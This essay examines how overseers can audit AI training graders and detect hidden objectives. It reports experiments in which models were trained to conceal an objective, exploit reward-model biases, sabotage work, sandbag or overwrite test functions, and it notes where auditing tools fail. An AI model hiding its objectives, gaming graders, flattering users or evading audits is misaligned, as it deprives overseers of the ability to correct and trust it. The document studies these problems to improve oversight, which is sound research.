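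In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI follow the rule "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." Programmers correct an AI by observing it, inferring its goals, comparing them with the goals they want it to have, and making a change. Concealment makes the inference less reliable, and therefore the correction too. An AI that wants to have good goals, and knows that its programmers understand those goals better than it does, has a reason to keep this process working.

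Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to follow the rule against hiding things from its programmers without exception, even when it had an apparently good argument for breaking it. Suppose that in 5 cases out of 100 the AI's goals have gone wrong, and in 1 case out of 100 the AI is sound but its programmers are about to make a harmful change. If the AI decides to hide something in all six cases, it is right in only one. Yudkowsky thought faulty goals were more likely and more dangerous than a harmful change by the programmers. He did not extend the rule to AI far more intelligent than people, because he could imagine wanting such an AI to conceal its actions from him.

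An AI whose goals have already gone wrong probably won't care about the rule. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI, while it was still cooperative, to help its programmers build a subsystem that writes a readable summary of its thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. If the AI later decided to hide something, the log would record that decision before the hiding began. He wanted this protection for the log even though he doubted that sealing off an AI's goals would work in the long term.

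The log helps only if it is detailed enough to include the decision and people can recognise the decision with tools the AI hasn't influenced. The written reasoning of current models often doesn't meet these conditions. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, o3 took actions aimed at its grader more often than it wrote about graders.

Yudkowsky also described a more expensive "flight recorder" that would store every input to the AI with its exact timing. The AI would run on hardware that always gives the same result from the same inputs, so people could reconstruct its state at any past moment. They could then search that state for a decision to hide something, using any tools developed since.

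These proposals all make a system readable to its programmers or auditors. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard calls for openness about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. He expects the objection that this would sacrifice a competitive advantage, and replies that the stakes for humanity outweigh it. His reply is a reason to accept some commercial loss, but it leaves open whether the public needs to read a grader or whether a regulator could do so on its behalf.

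### When the model has learned something else

Deep Blue pursued the objective written in its code, but a language model may not pursue what its grader rewards. Suppose a coding agent always scores 1 on the leap-year task. It might aim to write correct code, to pass whatever tests it faces, or to please the person who reads the result. All three goals can earn the same reward, so an overseer who reads the grader learns what training rewarded but not which goal the agent learned.

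Reading the grader shows the overseer which tasks to watch. If the grader accepts a function that special-cases four years, an agent that wants to pass tests may behave differently on that task from one that wants correct code. The overseer can then watch what the agent does on other tasks with the same weakness. Without the grader, the overseer would have to guess where the two kinds of agent would behave differently.

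Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a learned objective that a model's makers had tried to hide. They gave a version of Anthropic's model Claude the objective of pleasing reward models, whether or not this served users. Its training had three main parts:

1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate didn't belong. Another favoured a style of naming variables that Python programmers don't normally use.
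2. Further training, including reinforcement learning, rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases. The researchers left a few out as a test.
3. The model learned to keep its objective secret when people asked about it.

The biases left out of training show whether a model has learned a general objective or only a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated a simplified version of the procedure with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They left out five biases, and training on the others made the model exploit those five more often too. An overseer who read the reward function from that stage would have found none of the five in it. Even a complete and accurate copy would have listed many separate preferences but not the aim that connected them.

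### What the auditors could see

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. The fourth could only prompt the model through an API, which lets outside software use a model. The three teams with more access found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

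*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, concludes that the teams' success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Comparing the teams can't establish this by itself, because the fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights. But Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* supports the conclusion. When Anthropic later gave AI agents the same challenge, searching the training data and using tools that examine a model's internal activity were both key to success.

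The training data was unusually helpful because some of it described the biases in plain language. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search the data for "chocolate" and find a document about what reward models score highly. If a goal emerges by accident during reinforcement learning, the data may contain no such explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors need more than API access, but they would probably find less in the records of an ordinary training run.

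Auditors could also get the model to reveal its objective by changing its role. It had learned to keep the objective secret as an assistant, so researchers had it write the user's next message instead, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on Sheshadri and colleagues' replication of the model after they trained it to resist questioning. They did find a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited different biases, but they didn't test whether an auditor could have worked out the objective from it.

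### Later audits

Anthropic's AI auditor solved the challenge in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had used this challenge while developing the auditor, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Marks told VentureBeat that if people who are known to be good at finding hidden objectives examine a model and find none, this provides some assurance. The amount of assurance depends on how often they succeed. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If an auditor who finds 13% of hidden objectives reports none, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10% to 8.8%. If the auditor finds 42% of them, the chance falls to about 6%. An auditor would have to find about 91% of hidden objectives to bring the chance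 below 1%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a wider range of models. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of instilling it with two methods of teaching the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

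| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to a model's internals helped only modestly. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The investigator often failed to use a tool, or did not turn useful output into the right guess. An auditor who is given the weights may therefore still not understand them.

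The helper model's passages worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates of 83–87%. They helped much less with models trained on examples, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. This suggests that a real model may be harder to audit than the one in the original challenge, because reinforcement learning is more like learning from examples than from documents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors with access to models' internals could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

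Audits work better on models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five versions of Claude. They had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not trained them to hide it. Using an automated auditing agent, the auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours.

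The automated agent's summaries and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined about 2,100 conversations into one report. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The audit needed both a readable record and a person who read parts of it instead of relying on the summary.

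### What models learn from published descriptions

Publishing a grader can also inform future models, because developers train them on public text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions alone could affect behaviour. They trained models at Anthropic on invented documents that described Claude as hacking its rewards either often or never, but contained no demonstrations. This training could make reward hacking either more or less common.

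Models trained on text that described Claude as often hacking its rewards occasionally tried to overwrite the test functions in coding tasks. The later training normally used to make a model a helpful assistant removed behaviour this blatant. The researchers presented the work as preliminary, but a forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, argues that it has important implications for public discussion of AI risks.

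In another example, from *AuditBench*, researchers wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed a particular behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. Training Llama on these documents was enough to make it behave that way when a prompt told it that it was PRISM-4.

The documents about reward-model biases are a closer parallel to a published grader, because they described specific faults that a model could exploit. In the replication, the model learned about the five omitted biases only from documents, but it exploited them more after training had rewarded it for exploiting other biases. A published list of a grader's faults may therefore be most dangerous when a model's training already rewards it for pleasing graders.

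These experiments don't measure the effect of ordinary publication. The researchers wrote large sets of documents for them and concentrated those documents in a separate stage of training. Many of the documents also described how the model itself behaves, whereas a published test suite only describes what earns a high score. A single grader on a public website would be a tiny part of a model's training text. A popular benchmark could have more influence, because people copy its tests, discuss its weaknesses and post ways to cheat on them.

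An agent with internet access could also look up the grader during a task, without having to remember it from training. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got their false idea of the scorer from a published paper.

Developers can reduce the risk by filtering their training data. Benchmark authors often help by marking their files with a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that identifies pages to leave out. This works only if developers apply the filter and people who copy the tests keep the string. An agent that can search the web during a task needs a separate restriction.

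Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that publishing a document about how developers want a model to behave might reduce reward hacking. A list of answers that a grader wrongly accepts, however, gives the model something to exploit. Developers can therefore consider publishing the intended behaviour without the full grading code.

### Published specifications and unpublished graders

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents of this kind, which describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec first appeared in 2024, and Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. For the sabotage experiment, Treutlein and colleagues made one of their two harmless models by training it on documents derived from a version of the constitution.

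A public specification gives people a standard for judging a model. If a model flatters a user and the specification forbids flattery, the user can report a fault and the developer can't easily claim to have intended the behaviour. But the specification does not reveal every score used in training. A developer may combine many graders, including human ratings, reward models and automatic tests, and the weight of each can matter as much as what it rewards.

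In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

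A member of the public who had read the Model Spec could have recognised the flattery as a failure but couldn't have known about the new reward. An auditor who could read the reward function before the release might have asked whether people give a thumbs-up to flattery. The auditor would still have needed to test the model, because the effect depended on how users rate answers and how strongly the new reward influenced training.

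### Regulators and outside auditors

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to some information that the public can't see. Annex XI of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document, among other things, their training methods, their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. It doesn't cover free and open-source models unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

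Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and the officials must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products with a model receive different information under Annex XII, which doesn't include what the model optimises for. The Act requires a public summary of the training data, but no public statement of what training rewarded.

The phrase in Annex XI is short, and developers could interpret it narrowly. A company might write that it trained its model to give helpful answers and solve programming problems. This would describe the objective, but a regulator couldn't use it to find a missing century year or a badly weighted user rating. To check the grader, the regulator would need the code, any reward models, and the rules for combining their scores.

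The European Commission can obtain more when it evaluates a model itself. In some circumstances, the Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts. These powers could put the Commission in a much better position than the team that failed to find the hidden objective. The Act doesn't extend this access to every outside researcher.

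Other auditors depend on what the developer agrees to show them. As recently as August 2026, even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI for its evidence. The investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but reconstructing actions is a narrower task than finding out what a model has learned to pursue.

The auditing experiments suggest that a developer should give an auditor more than an API. An auditor with only an API may find open misbehaviour but has a poor chance of finding an objective that the model conceals. With the grader and the training data, the auditor could look for faults in the reward and then check whether the model exploits them. The auditor would then also hold commercially valuable information and a list of weaknesses, which someone could leak. The developer can limit that risk by having the auditor work on the developer's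 computers under a confidentiality agreement, but the auditor must still be free to report a serious problem.

### Committing to a grader without publishing it

A confidential audit leaves the public with another problem. A developer could train a model with one grader, write a better one afterwards, and show that version to the auditor. A hash commitment makes this substitution detectable without revealing the grader in advance. It works as follows:

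1. The developer puts all the grading code and its settings into one file, together with a long random number.
2. The developer runs the file through a hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters.
3. Before training begins, the developer publishes the fingerprint with a date and a name for the training run.
4. After training, the developer privately gives the auditor the file, including the random number.
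5. The auditor runs the same hash function on the file and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

A file always produces the same SHA-256 fingerprint, and changing even a single year in the tests produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, so if the two fingerprints match, the auditor can be confident that the file is the one the developer committed to.

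The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. If everyone knows the layout of the leap-year test file and that it contains four different years between 1900 and 2099, there are only about 65 million possible sets of years. Without the random number, an agent could compute the fingerprint for each set until one matched, which would take an ordinary computer a few minutes. A secret random number of 256 bits makes this search impossible in practice.

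The commitment must cover everything that can affect the score. If the file contains only the test code, a developer could change a reward model's weights, the instructions for an AI judge or how much user ratings count without changing the fingerprint. The developer could also publish commitments to ten different graders and later reveal only the one that looks most respectable. Requiring each commitment to name its training run, and allowing only one current commitment per run, would prevent that.

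A match proves that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the fingerprint, but not that training used the file. A developer could commit to a careful grader and then train the model with something else, or use the right code but feed it false inputs.

To check that a grader was the one used in training, an auditor would need records of the training. A developer could save the model at regular intervals and publish a fingerprint of each saved version, along with fingerprints of the data and grader used in between. The auditor would then choose some intervals at random, rerun the training for each, and compare the result with the next saved version. If the developer had secretly used another grader in a tenth of the intervals, thirty random checks would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

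This resembles Yudkowsky's flight recorder and has the same main drawback. Rerunning part of the training takes about as much computing power as that part originally took, and he noted that a full verification would require as much as the AI had used in its entire life. A large model's training is also hard to reproduce exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the result. An auditor might have to accept a close match, which would leave some room for cheating.

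Developers also have legitimate reasons to change a grader during training, such as fixing a test that accepts wrong answers. They can publish a new fingerprint for each version and keep the old files. The auditor can then see exactly what changed and ask why.
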